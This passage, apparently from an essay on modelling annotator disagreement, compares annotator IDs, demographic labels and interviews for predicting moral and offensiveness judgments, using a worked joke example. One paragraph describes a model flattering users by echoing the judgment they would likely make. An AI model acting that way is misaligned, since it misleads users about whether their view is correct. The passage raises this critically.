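In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues found that an annotator's identification number, which lets a model learn from that person's past ratings, helped the model more than four demographic labels did. They trained each version 30 times with different random starting points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The identification number also made the predicted spread of ratings more realistic, especially for texts on which annotators disagreed. But it doesn't help with a new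 annotator until the model has seen some of their ratings.

### Costs of knowing the person

Information about individuals is expensive to collect. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. That may be worthwhile if researchers reuse the data for many questions, but not for a single question. Using ratings people have already given is cheaper, but a new user of a website has none.

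Individual information can also expose people, because a value profile may reveal someone's politics or religion even if they never stated them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people describe their own values, so they can choose what to disclose. Group labels can also identify people in combination. In one of the datasets in *Beyond Demographics*, only one annotator was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less, so those four labels identify him.

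A model that can predict a user's moral judgments can also flatter the user. If someone asks whether it was wrong to lie to a friend, and the model gives the judgment they are most likely to make, it will often tell them that they were right. Tests of individual prediction would count this as a success. Predicting the user's view is useful for deciding which objections to explain, but it is no evidence that the view is correct. Sorensen and colleagues propose using broader groups of people with similar values, partly to avoid too much personalisation, though a model that uses such groups could also repeat their members' views back to them.

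### When group labels are still useful

Labels help correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the religious community makes up a tenth of a website's users, and 20% of the other users find the joke offensive. Across all users, the figure is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. If half of the website's annotators came from the community, the figure among annotators would be 40%. With labels, the website can weight each group by its share of users and get 24% again, even though the labels explain little about individuals.

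Location matters when the question is about local law or custom. For example, whether a shop may open on Sunday depends on where it is. A law applies even to people who disagree with it, so disagreement within a country is no reason to ignore the country when answering such questions. The relevant label is the place where something happens, which may not match a person's nationality or ethnicity.

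Labels can also show that a majority has outvoted a minority whose objections are concentrated in one community. A vote of all users would keep the joke, since 76% do not find it offensive, although most of the community do. This conflict can occur even when the between-group share is small; here it is only about 8%. Xu and Jurgens warn that seeking a consensus can hide minority views, but also that models which group annotators by their demographics can understate the variation within each group. Reporting that 60% of the community object avoids both problems.

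For the same reason, researchers need labels to check which groups a model serves badly, even if the model never receives the labels. In the study by Park and colleagues, using interviews and surveys instead of labels reduced the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points. But it increased the gap between groups with different levels of religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

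### Choosing the input

The suitable input depends on the aim, as the joke example shows. Suppose half of the community usually objects to jokes about religion and the other half rarely does. If 90% of the first half and 30% of the second find this joke offensive, then 60% of the whole community finds it offensive.

The best input for predicting one person's judgment is their earlier judgments or an interview, if they agree to its use. With the community label alone, the model guesses correctly 60% of the time. If earlier judgments show which half of the community someone belongs to, the model can guess "offensive" for the first half and "not offensive" for the second. It will then be right for 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall.

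The best input for reproducing the community's spread of answers is the community label and answers from a representative sample of members. If the website needs simulated individuals, half should come from each type, with one type finding the joke offensive 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. If the model always gave each type's majority answer, 50% of the simulated members would find the joke offensive instead of 60%, and there would be no disagreement within each type.

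**To choose one answer,** the website needs the spread of opinion in each group, which a model can estimate, and a rule for weighing the groups' interests, which people have to choose. Most of the community would remove the joke, but most users overall would keep it. If only the community's interests count, and the joke offends 60% of its members but doesn't bother the other 40%, the website should remove it unless removal harms each member who doesn't mind the joke more than 1.5 times (60% ÷ 40%) as much as keeping it harms each member it offends.
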